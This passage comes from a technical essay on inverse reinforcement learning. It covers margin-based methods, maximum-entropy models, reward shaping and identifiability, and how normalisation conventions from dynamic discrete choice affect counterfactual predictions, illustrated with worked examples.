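The Ng–Russell programme compares actions state by state and needs the expert's full policy. With only recorded trajectories, it is easier to compare the total rewards of whole policies. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known state features, w·φ(s). The value of a policy is then w·μ, where μ, called the policy's feature expectations, lists the discounted amount of each feature that the policy collects.

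Their algorithm starts with a list containing one arbitrary policy and repeats two steps. First, it finds the weights w, with ‖w‖ at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin t. Then it computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when t falls below a chosen tolerance ε.

In the two-state example, suppose the features indicate A and B and the agent starts in A. The expert collects μ = (1, 9). If the first policy stays in A forever, it collects (10, 0). The difference is (−9, 9), so the best weights are (−0.71, 0.71), with a margin of 12.7. The best policy for these weights is the expert's own, so it joins the list. On the next round, no weights can give the expert a positive margin over every policy on the list, because its own policy is one of them. The largest margin is therefore zero, and w = 0 attains it.

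So zero weights become optimal exactly when the expert can no longer beat the policies found so far. This doesn't harm the algorithm, which by then has the policy it needs. But a user who wanted the reward and read off the last set of weights might find that they are all zero.

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) fix a margin for each alternative policy and look for the smallest weights that achieve these margins. The observer specifies a loss for each departure from the expert, such as one point for every wrong action, and the expert must beat each alternative policy by at least that policy's total loss. The more a path departs from the expert's, the worse it must be. They allow violations but penalize them, since real demonstrations are rarely optimal under any available weights.

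Adding an action's loss to its reward reduces its gap by the same amount, and the expert must remain optimal after the addition. If no violations are allowed, the rule for an expert who visits every state is therefore g(s,a) ≥ loss(s,a). In the two-state example, with a loss of 1 for each wrong action, both gaps must be at least 1. The smallest weights that achieve this are −0.56 for A and 0.56 for B.

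Ratliff and colleagues penalise the squared length of the weights. Unlike the L1 penalty, a squared penalty is negligible near zero, so a small enough step away from zero always improves the objective if it improves the margin. In the example, if the objective is the largest violation plus λ/2 times ‖w‖², the weights stay at ±0.56 until λ reaches 16.2 and then shrink in proportion to 1/λ. At λ = 180 they are ±0.05, which still makes the expert's policy the only optimal one.

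The best weights can still be zero if the expert has the same feature totals as the policies with the greatest loss. For example, if the only feature were elapsed time, every policy would have the same feature total and the best weight would be zero. Contradictory demonstrations can also produce zero weights by canceling each other out.

The method was built for robots that plan routes over maps. Ratliff and colleagues trained it first on a path that kept to the road and then on one that seemed chosen to stay hidden. On a part of the map held out from training, the two learned costs produced visibly different routes, each similar in style to its training path. The evidence is qualitative, but it shows that a learned cost can carry over to new terrain when the features describe that terrain well.

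### Requiring a margin for everything the expert avoids

A sum of margins can leave some gaps at zero. Kim and colleagues describe a stricter rule, the coverage penalty, which requires the slack from the integral constraint to be at least δ for every state-action pair that the demonstrators never visit. With one optimal expert who visits both states of the example, both gaps must be at least δ. This excludes every degenerate reward, as well as the two rewards from the previous section that put the whole gap on a single action.

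Kim and colleagues consider several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far it falls short of the best policy. They prove that under any reward that passes the test, a policy's shortfall is at least δ times the share of its discounted time spent on unvisited pairs, minus the smallest stated limit. That share is at most 1, so the bound is uninformative unless δ exceeds that limit.

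The coverage penalty is a restriction because an expert who is indifferent between two actions might always take the same one. The action not taken then has a true gap of zero, so the rule excludes the true reward however small δ is.

Even after this, many rewards remain. Kim and colleagues pick one by choosing a baseline policy that they know or assume to be much worse than the demonstrators, then selecting the reward that maximises the demonstrators' average advantage over it. They suggest using random behaviour if no natural baseline is available. Degenerate rewards give the baseline and the demonstrators the same total, so this method doesn't select them if any feasible reward gives the demonstrators a higher total than the baseline.

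In the two-state example, if the agent starts in A, the rewards sum to one and the baseline acts at random, this rule puts the whole reward on staying in B. The L1 penalty leads to the same reward when rewards depend on the action, and this reward fails in the same way if the actions swap effects.

Kim and colleagues' experiments use the baseline rule without the coverage penalty. The first is a 20 by 20 gridworld with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knows only one shortcut. They measured returns under the inferred reward and calculated how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best possible return. As the number of demonstrators grew from 1 to 20, the average shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. For a rival method that models the demonstrators as noisy, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. When each new demonstrator knew all the earlier shortcuts plus one more, the shortfall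 fell from 0.428 to 0.002, while the rival's fell from 0.594 to 0.330.

These are large differences, but a constant reward would have a shortfall of zero on this measure, because every policy is optimal under it. The test therefore shows that the inferred rewards are close to feasible for the optimal policy, but it cannot show that they are informative.

The second experiment does better on this point. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score solutions to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to simple tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of the five demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The baseline wrote "unknown" everywhere. The test was whether the model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool. They gave a constant reward a win rate of 0.5.

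The win rate was 0.637 with one demonstrator and 0.752 with five. The rival averaged 0.323, which is worse than chance. The inferred scores therefore carry some information about the task. But neither experiment compares the baseline rule with another way of choosing from the same feasible set, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the rule and how much from the constraints on the demonstrators.

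### Is a large margin evidence about the expert?

The size of the margins doesn't affect an optimal expert's behaviour, so a preference for large ones comes from the analyst. Ng and Russell call their criteria heuristics in the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and The Gradient notes that they expected others might be useful too.

One reply is that the reward may not matter. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the expert's reward. If a policy's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, its total reward is within ε of the expert's under every weight vector of length at most 1, including the true one. So in their gridworld experiments, they measured how close the learned policies came to the expert's feature expectations and return. Ratliff and colleagues also aim to reproduce behaviour, and they value the margin because it adds some robustness.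 If the expert's route is best by a wide margin, small errors in the learned costs won't change the planner's choice.

I think this reply works for imitation in the same environment, but it doesn't extend to transfer. Suppose the true rewards in the three rooms are 0.5, 0 and 1. The expert still always goes right, because room 3 is worth the trip. For λ between 1.8 and 2, the programme returns −1, 0 and 1. If someone then locked room 3, the expert would settle in room 1, while an agent with the inferred reward would settle in room 2 and get 0.5 less true reward than the expert at every step. A larger margin in the original environment does not protect against this.

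Lazzati and Metelli propose a different selection rule for such cases in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025). They take a bounded part of the feasible set and deploy the average of the policies that its rewards induce in the new setting. They show that planning with the average reward of that part, its centroid, produces this policy. This avoids relying on one extreme reward, but the analyst still has to choose the bounds.

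The objection is stronger for a noisy expert, because a noisy expert's behaviour does carry evidence about the sizes of the gaps. A rule that makes every gap as large as the bound permits does not use this evidence.

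## What does assuming a noisy expert settle?

If the observer knows exactly how the frequency of a mistake depends on how much value it loses, a noisy expert's behaviour determines the gaps in value between actions. This rules out every degenerate reward, unless the expert acts completely at random. The behaviour does not determine the state values V, so one number per state remains free.

The usual model of a noisy expert includes a policy regulariser, which is a term in the expert's own objective. It changes which rewards explain the expert, and it is an assumption about the expert that may be false. The L1 penalty in Ng and Russell's programme regularises the reward instead, and the analyst adds it to choose among rewards that already explain the expert.

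### From choice probabilities to rewards

Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy IRL in 2008. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) describe it in two equivalent ways in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. In one, the observer looks for the most random behaviour that matches certain features of the observed behaviour. In the other, the expert is entropy-regularised, meaning that it maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The bonus at each step is λH, where H = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy of the expert's choice and λ is the temperature.

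Let V(s) now be the largest discounted total of rewards and bonuses that the expert can expect from s, and let Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] as before. In each state the expert picks probabilities that maximise Σₐ π(a|s)Q(s,a) + λH. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, solves this with a Lagrange multiplier. At the maximum, Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) must be the same number for every action. The probabilities are therefore proportional to exp(Q/λ), and since they sum to one, the common number is

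V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

This equation and the definition of Q together form the soft Bellman equation. The right-hand side is a smoothed maximum, which exceeds the largest Q by at most λ times the logarithm of the number of actions. Kang proves that the soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution for each reward.

Economists derived the same equation from a different model, called dynamic discrete choice. In this model, the reward for each action includes a random shock that only the expert sees, and the expert takes the best action given those shocks. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are again proportional to exp(Q/λ). This expert never makes a mistake, but its choices look random to an observer who can't see the shocks. Kang shows that no record of states and actions can distinguish the two models.

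Since λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), replacing Q by its definition gives

r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s')] + λ log π(a|s).

This is the formula for an optimal expert with −λ log π(a|s) in place of the gap g(s,a). The observed probabilities determine the last term, whereas the gap was free. (The term is negative even for the best action, because V lies above the largest Q. The gap between two actions is λ times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.)

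In the two-state example, suppose λ = 1 and the true reward is 0 in A and 1 in B. The expert can reach A or B in one step from either state, so V(B) = V(A) + 1, and the soft Bellman equation reduces to 0.1·V(A) = log(1 + e^0.9) = 1.241. This gives V(A) = 12.41 and V(B) = 13.41. The expert moves from A to B with probability e^0.9/(1 + e^0.9) = 0.711 and stays at B with the same probability. These values exceed the optimal expert's 9 and 10 only because they include the bonuses. Of the 12.41 at A, 6.40 is expected reward and 6.01 is expected bonuses.

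An observer can recover the gap from the expert's action probabilities. At A, the expert moves 71.1% of the time and stays 28.9% of the time, so the gap is log(0.711/0.289) = 0.9.

### Which rewards drop out

Under a constant reward, all actions in a state have the same Q, so an entropy-regularised expert would choose among them uniformly. A single state where the expert's action probabilities are unequal therefore rules out every constant reward. It also rules out the less obvious degenerate rewards, which likewise give all actions in a state the same Q. The table shows how an expert with λ = 1 would act under each of the six rewards that explained the optimal expert equally well in the first section.

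| Reward | Probability of moving at A | Probability of staying at B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| Zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True times three | 0.937 | 0.937 |
| Shaped | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| Other gaps | 0.996 | 0.626 |

Only the shaped reward still matches. In the last row, the probabilities imply gaps of 5.42 and 0.52, whereas the optimal expert's gaps under that row's reward were 5 and 0.1. The difference comes from the bonuses. The two actions at B are almost equally good, so the expert loses little by acting randomly there, and the bonus for doing so makes B more valuable than its rewards alone would.

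Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write maximum-entropy IRL as a search for the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best achievable total, including entropy bonuses. Without the bonuses, the zero reward would always be a solution, because every policy is optimal under it. With them, the best policy under the zero reward acts uniformly and collects 6.93 in the example, while the expert collects 6.01. The expert's shortfall is therefore 0.92 under the zero reward and none under the true reward.

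*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that, for tasks of fixed length, this shortfall equals λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) between the expert's trajectories and those of the policy that the reward induces. With unlimited data, minimising the shortfall is the same as choosing the reward that makes the observed actions most likely. The noisy model therefore replaces the analyst's preference for large margins with a likelihood.

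### Two rewards give the same policy exactly when they differ by shaping

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider any policy that gives every action a positive probability and any function V of the state. They prove that exactly one reward, given by the formula above, makes that policy optimal for the entropy-regularised expert with V as its value. Potential shaping is therefore the only remaining ambiguity, and the proof is short when λ and the transitions are known.

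Suppose that two rewards r₁ and r₂ lead to the same policy, with values V₁ and V₂. Write out the formula for each and subtract. The λ log π terms cancel, which leaves

r₂(s,a) − r₁(s,a) = Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')], where Φ = V₂ − V₁.

So the two rewards differ by shaping. Conversely, adding Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')] to r₁, for any Φ, leaves the expert's action probabilities unchanged. If the new value is V₁ + Φ, then the new Q is r₁ + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')] + γE[V₁(s') + Φ(s')], which is the old Q plus Φ(s). Adding the same number to every Q in a state raises the smoothed maximum by that number, so V₁ + Φ satisfies the soft Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so V₁ + Φ is the new value. Q and V both change by Φ(s), so the differences Q − V, which determine the probabilities, stay the same.

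Cao and colleagues also make the result plausible by counting. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves n numbers free. In the example, 4 − 2 = 2 numbers remain free, namely V(A) and V(B).

They also ran a numerical test with 10 states, 5 actions and a randomly generated reward. From six random initialisations, they fitted a reward and a value function to the exact policy. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy with errors on the order of one in ten thousand, but they did not match the true reward. More data would not have helped, because the fit already used the exact policy.

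### Other kinds of noise

Entropy is only one possible regulariser. Jeon and colleagues subtract a general strongly convex function Ω of the action probabilities from the reward at each step. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that strict convexity is enough to guarantee a single optimal policy for each reward. Under a constant reward, that policy is the one that minimises Ω in every state. For the usual symmetric choices of Ω it is uniform, so any non-uniform expert again rules out a constant reward.

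Jeon and colleagues showed that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any such Ω, but they did not prove that all solutions differ only by shaping. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the reward formula to strongly convex differentiable regularisers. Changing the regulariser changes the recovered reward but not the amount of freedom left.

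The choice of Ω can greatly change the inferred values. If Ω is half the sum of the squared probabilities, a case of what Jeon and colleagues call Tsallis entropy, an expert choosing between two actions whose values differ by Δ takes the better one with probability (1 + Δ)/2, up to a maximum of 1. An expert who takes the better action 60% of the time in one state and 90% of the time in another then has value gaps of 0.2 and 0.8. Under the entropy model with λ = 1, the same behaviour implies gaps of 0.41 and 2.20. The larger gap is 4 times the smaller in the first case and 5.4 times in the second, so rescaling cannot make the two sets of gaps match.

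This regulariser also brings back some of the ambiguity. Once Δ reaches 1, the expert never takes the worse action, so the observer learns only that the gap is at least 1. The formula gives the exact gaps only where every action has positive probability.

Behaviour in a single environment cannot show that the entropy model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the model can explain any policy that gives every action a positive probability. If the expert chooses in some other way, the inferred reward is still well defined, but it may not be the expert's.

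An epsilon-greedy expert takes the best action, except that with a fixed probability it picks an action at random. The 2022 paper on multiple experts notes that this policy reveals which action is best but not by how much. Suppose the expert in the example picks at random 57.8% of the time. It then moves at A with probability 0.422 + 0.289 = 0.711, the same as the entropy-regularised expert. An observer who assumes entropy regularisation will infer a gap of 0.9, although for this expert the gap could be any positive number.

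### A reward that restates the policy

Since V is free, we can set it to zero. The formula then gives r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s), so the logarithm of the expert's policy, scaled by λ, is a reward that explains the expert perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* calls this a trivial optimum, because computing it only requires copying the policy and taking logarithms. To check it at λ = 1, suppose V is zero at every next state. Then Q = log π, so the exponentials of Q sum to one over the actions, and V, the logarithm of that sum, is zero as assumed.

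In the example, the log-policy reward is −0.34 for moving from A and for staying in B, and −1.24 for the other two actions. It differs from the true reward by shaping, with the soft values 12.41 and 13.41 as the potential.

Shaping preserves the differences between policies' total rewards, so this reward can be used to compare policies as long as the environment stays the same. An agent that starts in A, moves to B and stays there earns 9 under the true reward, and one that stays in A forever earns 0. Under the log-policy reward, the totals are −3.41 and −12.41, which also differ by 9. If the expert were optimal instead of noisy, the feasible rewards would allow this difference to be any non-negative number. The 2025 paper proves that the differences are preserved in general, and van der Laan and colleagues use this result to estimate policy differences statistically, with the log policy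 as what they call a pseudo-reward.

The log-policy reward fails under transfer. If the two actions swap effects, a noisy agent with the true reward adapts. It chooses the action that leads to B with probability 0.711 at every step, so in the long run it spends 71.1% of its time there. Under the log-policy reward, both states are worth the same after the swap, so the agent still chooses "move" in A and "stay" in B with probability 0.711. Both choices now lead to A, so in the long run this agent spends 71.1% of its time in A.

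An algorithm that searches over all rewards may well return this reward. Jeon and colleagues derive the corresponding reward for a general Ω and design their learning method to recover it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider candidate rewards of the form λ log p, where p is any policy in some class. They prove that maximum-entropy IRL over these rewards is equivalent to fitting a policy from that class by maximum likelihood, so the reward adds nothing to an imitation of the expert.

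Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call log-policy rewards myopic, because an agent that optimises them can ignore the future. Cao and colleagues suggest that many IRL methods tacitly assume a myopic expert. They argue that maximum-entropy IRL makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so each action's probability should be proportional to exp(r).

That inference doesn't hold in general, because the probabilities sum to one over whole trajectories, not at each step. Suppose the expert in the example starts in A and takes two actions, without discounting. The two trajectories that begin with a move each have a total reward of 1, and the two that begin with staying each have a total of 0. The expert therefore moves first with probability e/(1 + e) = 0.731, even though both actions have the same immediate reward. Action probabilities in this model can thus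 depend on later rewards, and a myopic reward is only one of the solutions the model allows.

### States that no expert reaches

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the policy in every state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour drop this assumption and allow continuous states and actions in tasks of fixed length. They prove that two rewards produce the same distribution over trajectories exactly when they differ only by shaping and arbitrary changes on a set of state-action pairs that the expert visits with probability zero.

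They also show that these null sets are the same for every entropy-regularised expert, whatever its reward. Each such expert gives every action a positive probability, so it eventually tries every route out of its starting states. The states it never visits therefore depend only on the environment and where it starts.

Noise therefore helps with coverage. An optimal expert who starts in B stays there and reveals little about A, but the noisy expert leaves B 28.9% of the time, so the observer also learns how it behaves in A. Noise doesn't help with state C from the discussion of the integral constraint, because no action leads there. If the expert never starts in C, the rewards there can take any value, however high. In a continuous problem, one can also change the reward at a single point that the expert has no chance of hitting exactly.

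### Temperature and the deterministic limit

The probabilities depend on Q and V only after division by λ. Tripling the true reward at λ = 1 raises the probability of moving at A from 0.711 to 0.937, so an observer who knows that λ is 1 can reject the tripled reward. If λ triples too, the probability returns to 0.711. A known temperature thus fixes the scale of the reward, and without one, behaviour fixes only the ratio of reward to temperature. Van der Laan and colleagues set λ to 1 for this reason and measure rewards in the resulting units. (What an unknown temperature leaves open is the subject of a later section.)

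An observer who sets λ = 1 and requires r(B) − r(A) to be 2 therefore excludes the example's true reward, and shaping cannot recover it.

As the temperature falls, the gaps remain identifiable in principle but become hard to measure. In the example, the values approach the optimal expert's 9 and 10, and the gap is 0.9 for every λ. But the probability of staying at A shrinks, to about 1 in 8,100 at λ = 0.1 and 1 in 66 million at λ = 0.05. In a thousand visits to A, an observer would probably never see either of these two experts stay there. Estimating the probability of staying from its observed frequency would then give zero, and the formula would assign staying a reward of minus infinity.

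At λ = 0, the last term of the formula no longer determines anything, and the reward is as ambiguous as it is for an optimal expert. The noisy model is therefore most informative about experts who make mistakes often enough for an observer to count, and least informative about very good ones.

### Regularising the reward as well

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a learner to imitate the expert and a cost function to distinguish the two. It combines both kinds of regularisation, with an optional entropy bonus for the learner and a convex penalty on the cost. Ho and Ermon chose the penalty so that the best cost against a given learner is log D(s,a), where D(s,a) is the probability an ideal classifier gives that the state-action pair (s,a) came from the learner rather than the expert.

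For any given learner, the penalty determines a single cost on the pairs that the learner or the expert visits, but this cost changes as the learner trains. Once the learner visits every pair as often as the expert does, the classifier cannot distinguish the two. D is then one half and the cost is log 0.5 = −0.69 for every pair. Without an entropy bonus, perfect imitation therefore results in a constant reward.

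With an entropy bonus, GAIL's learner can't match a non-uniform expert exactly, because an exact match would make the cost constant, and the learner would then act uniformly. Suppose the expert chooses once between two actions, taking the better one with probability 0.711, and the learner's bonus has weight λ = 1. The learner and the cost balance when the learner takes the better action with probability 0.572. The reward (minus the cost) then favours that action by 0.29, which fits the learner's behaviour, whereas the expert's behaviour implies a difference of 0.9 at the same λ.

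Adversarial IRL changes the classifier so that it contains a reward. Jeon and colleagues give the probability that a pair came from the expert as exp(r)/(exp(r) + π), where π is the learner's policy. When the learner matches the expert, this probability must be one half, so r = log π. If the reward can take any form, training therefore ends at this reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* therefore treats both methods as ways to estimate the policy, and fixes the reward in a separate step by choosing V by convention.

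## Can the remaining freedom be fixed by convention?

A convention can fix the one number per state that a noisy expert's behaviour leaves undetermined. The choice of convention doesn't affect predictions as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. If either changes, different conventions generally give different predictions, so choosing one means assuming something about the expert's reward that could be false. Most of the work on this comes from economics, where researchers usually estimate rewards to predict how people or firms would respond to a new policy.

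### Declaring one action's reward known

The standard convention in economics is to choose an anchor action, whose reward the analyst assumes is known in every state, usually zero. Analysts tend to pick doing nothing, keeping the status quo or staying out of a market. John Rust showed in 1994 that behaviour alone does not determine the reward, and Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that adding an anchor action determines it completely.

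The proof starts from the formula for a noisy expert, r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s')] + λ log π(a|s). Write a* for the anchor action, which may differ from state to state. Setting r(s,a*) = 0 and rearranging gives one equation per state:

V(s) = γE[V(s') | s, a*] − λ log π(a*|s).

The observer knows everything in these equations except V, and they have only one solution. Suppose V₁ and V₂ both solve them, and let D be the largest difference between them in any state. Subtracting one set of equations from the other cancels the logarithms, so the difference in each state is γ times an average of the differences in the next states, which is at most γD. So D ≤ γD, and since γ is less than 1, D must be zero.

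A solution V also exists, namely the discounted sum of −λ log π(a*|s) over the states an agent would pass through if it always took the anchor action. Substituting this V into the formula gives the reward of every other action. This works only if the expert takes the anchor action with nonzero probability in every state, because otherwise the logarithm is infinite.

In the two-state example with λ = 1, the expert stays at A with probability 0.289 and at B with probability 0.711. If the anchor is "stay", the equations are

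- V(A) = 0.9·V(A) + 1.241, so V(A) = 12.41
- V(B) = 0.9·V(B) + 0.341, so V(B) = 3.41

The formula then gives a reward of 9 for moving from A and −9 for moving from B. If the anchor is "move", each state's equation contains the other state's value, and solving them together gives V(A) = 7.67 and V(B) = 8.15. The reward for staying is then −0.47 at A and 0.47 at B.

Both rewards reproduce the expert's choice probabilities exactly, but both are wrong. Staying in B really earns 1, even though "stay" looks like a natural anchor because it amounts to doing nothing. The reward with "stay" as anchor is the shaped reward from the first section with 1 subtracted from every entry, so it is just as misleading.

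Without an anchor, the expert's behaviour gives two equations for the four rewards:

- r(A,move) = 9 + 10·r(A,stay) − 9·r(B,stay)
- r(B,move) = −9 − 9·r(A,stay) + 10·r(B,stay)

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) explain in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* that the rewards of one action, the anchor, can take any values, and the data then determine the rewards of the other actions. Any other set of assumptions that singles out one reward is equivalent to stating the anchor's reward in every state, so an analyst who uses such assumptions has implicitly chosen those values, even without mentioning an anchor.

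### Fixing an average instead

Sometimes no single action has a reward that anyone could plausibly claim to know. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the convention by fixing an average. The analyst chooses a reference policy ν and a known function g of the state, and requires that

Σₐ ν(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s) in every state.

When g is zero, a ν that always takes the same action gives the ordinary anchor, and a uniform ν makes the rewards in each state sum to zero.

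The earlier proof carries over after averaging the formula over ν, which gives

V(s) = g(s) + γE_ν[V(s')] − λ Σₐ ν(a|s) log π(a|s),

where E_ν averages over the next states under ν. The right-hand side again multiplies any difference between two candidate solutions by at most γ, so there is exactly one V and one reward. Van der Laan and colleagues also give the answer in closed form for λ = 1. Let q be the ordinary action value of following ν when the reward is log π(a|s) − g(s). The normalised reward is then g(s) plus the amount by which q(s,a) exceeds its ν-average in that state. A programmer can therefore estimate the expert's policy, evaluate one fixed policy with standard software, and subtract.

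In the example, the sum-to-zero rule gives both states the same value, 7.91. It splits each gap evenly, so the expert's preferred actions get a reward of 0.45 and the others get −0.45.

An average can also be based on evidence, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests using records of outcomes, for example from patients who received standard care. Recording the expert's average reward in each state of the example would have given 0 in A and 1 in B. If ν is the expert's own policy and g is set to those averages, the theorem returns the true reward, which is the only reward that satisfies the constraint.

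Averages also have a statistical advantage. If the expert seldom takes the anchor action, the logarithm of its probability is hard to estimate, and the errors accumulate over the discounted future. The same paper finds that its method performs better than an earlier anchor-based one when the anchor is rare or there are many actions.

### Blocking the door

To see what the choice of convention changes, suppose the door out of A is blocked, so that choosing "move" at A now leaves the expert in A. The expert knows this, and its reward, temperature and discount factor are unchanged. The last column of the table gives the predicted probability that it chooses "move" at A. The column before it gives the predicted probability of "move" at A when the door is open and the expert gets an extra reward of 1 for each step on which it stays in A.

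| Reward | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | Move at A, originally | With 1 extra for staying | With door blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| "Stay" as anchor | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.9999 |
| "Move" as anchor | −0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Sum to zero | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
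| log π | −1.24 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −1.24 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.71 |

All five rewards predict the same response to the payment, but only the true one correctly predicts the response to the blocked door. With the door blocked, both actions at A lead to the same place and earn the same true reward, so the expert has no reason to prefer either.

If the anchor's true reward is not zero, declaring it zero shapes the true reward, with a potential Φ equal to minus the value of taking the anchor action forever. Staying forever is worth 0 in A and 10 in B, so using "stay" as the anchor subtracts 10 from the value of B. To leave behaviour unchanged, the inferred reward must give 9 for the step into B, which is 10 discounted by one step. It must also subtract 10 from the reward for the step out, which turns the true reward of 1 into −9. If the door is blocked, the agent receives the 9 without reaching B,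 where leaving would bring the −9.

The observed behaviour does not limit the size of this error. After the change, the log-odds of choosing "move" at A are r(A,move) − r(A,stay), which equals 9 + 9·(r(A,stay) − r(B,stay)) by the first of the two equations above. The data do not constrain the difference r(A,stay) − r(B,stay), so the probability of choosing "move" could be anything between 0 and 1.

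However, if the anchor's true reward is the same in every state, the potential is constant and the inferred reward is off only by a constant. In a task that never ends, this constant doesn't affect behaviour, whatever the transitions. To predict behaviour in such a task, the analyst therefore needs to know only that the anchor's reward doesn't vary between states, not its value.

Rust's model of bus maintenance relies on an assumption of this kind. Each period, the operator either keeps a bus's engine or replaces it. According to Kalouptsidi and colleagues, Rust assumed that replacement costs the same at every mileage and set the running cost of a new engine to zero. They point out that the replacement cost could vary with mileage, because the old engine may have a resale value that depends on its age.

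### A normalisation or a restriction?

Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it fixes the location of the reward without limiting which preferences the model can represent. This is correct for behaviour in the original environment, since for any anchor and any policy that gives every action a positive probability, exactly one reward fits. But the blocked door example shows that different conventions predict different behaviour in other environments, so the anchor is a restriction when the reward is transferred.

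Economists call a prediction about changed conditions a counterfactual, and say that behaviour identifies it if every reward that fits the data gives the same prediction. Kalouptsidi and colleagues credit two 2014 papers, one by Victor Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki and one by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang, with two results for tasks without a fixed end. Behaviour identifies the counterfactual if the change adds stated amounts to the reward, but generally doesn't if it alters the transitions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues extend these results to almost any change in the model.

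When shaping is the only ambiguity, these results amount to one test. A change is safe if every shaping term under the old conditions is still a shaping term under the new ones.

| Change | Does past behaviour identify the response? |
| --- | --- |
| Add a stated amount to any rewards | Yes |
| Remove an action but keep every state | Yes |
| Multiply all rewards by the same positive number | Yes |
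| Change the temperature by a known factor | Yes |
| Multiply the reward of one action only | No |
| Add an action | Only if it is a suitable mixture of existing ones |
| Change the transitions or the discount factor | Only in special cases |
| Give one group another group's reward for one action | No |
| Give one group another group's rewards for all actions | Only if the two groups' transitions match in a certain way |

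Removing an action is safe because the shaping terms of the remaining actions don't change. Multiplying one action's reward is unsafe because it also multiplies that action's shaping term but not the others. If that action is the anchor, whose reward is set to zero, the analyst's model predicts no response because the reward stays zero.

A new action is a problem because the analyst has to specify its reward, and the data don't determine the zero point of the reward scale in any state. In the example, adding an action that tosses a coin to choose between staying and moving would be safe if its reward is the average of the rewards for those two actions. Adding an action that always leads to A with a reward of 0 would be unsafe.

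For changed transitions, the test takes a matrix form. Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, let J be the anchor, and let r_a and r_J be the lists of the two actions' rewards across states. Eliminating V from the formula gives

r_a = M_a r_J + terms the observer knows, where M_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹.

If only the transitions change, the response is identified exactly when M_a stays the same for every action. With "stay" as the anchor, the row of M_move for state A is originally (10, −9), the two coefficients in the equation for r(A,move). Blocking the door changes this row to (1, 0), so the response is not identified.

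Predicting how much better off the expert would be is harder than predicting what it would do. If all rewards double, the predicted behaviour is the same under every convention, but the expert's gain depends on the level of V, which the data don't determine. If the change instead adds stated payments to the rewards, neither prediction depends on the convention.

### A firm that enters and leaves a market

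Kalouptsidi and colleagues measure the resulting error in a simulated market, where they know the true reward. Each period a firm decides whether to be active. An active firm earns a profit that depends on demand and pays a fixed cost of 5.5, except in the period it enters, when it pays only an entry cost of 9. A firm that leaves receives a scrap value of 10 for its equipment. The discount factor is 0.95.

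Data on entry costs and scrap values are rare, so analysts usually set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues try both, using the firm's exact choice probabilities, so there is no sampling error. The last three rows of the table give the probability that a firm outside the market enters when demand is low.

| | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
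| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Entry now | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Entry with a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Entry after a 10% cut in the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

Setting the scrap value to zero makes staying out the reference point, with a reward of zero. But a firm that enters can actually collect a scrap value of 10 one period later, which is worth 9.5 today. A model without scrap value subtracts this 9.5 from the entry cost of 9, so the firm appears to receive 0.5 for entering instead of paying 9.

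Setting the fixed cost to zero makes an active firm appear to earn 5.5 more every period, which is worth 110 if it goes on forever. The estimated scrap value must then rise by 110 to explain why firms still leave, and the estimated entry cost must rise by 104.5 to explain why more firms don't enter.

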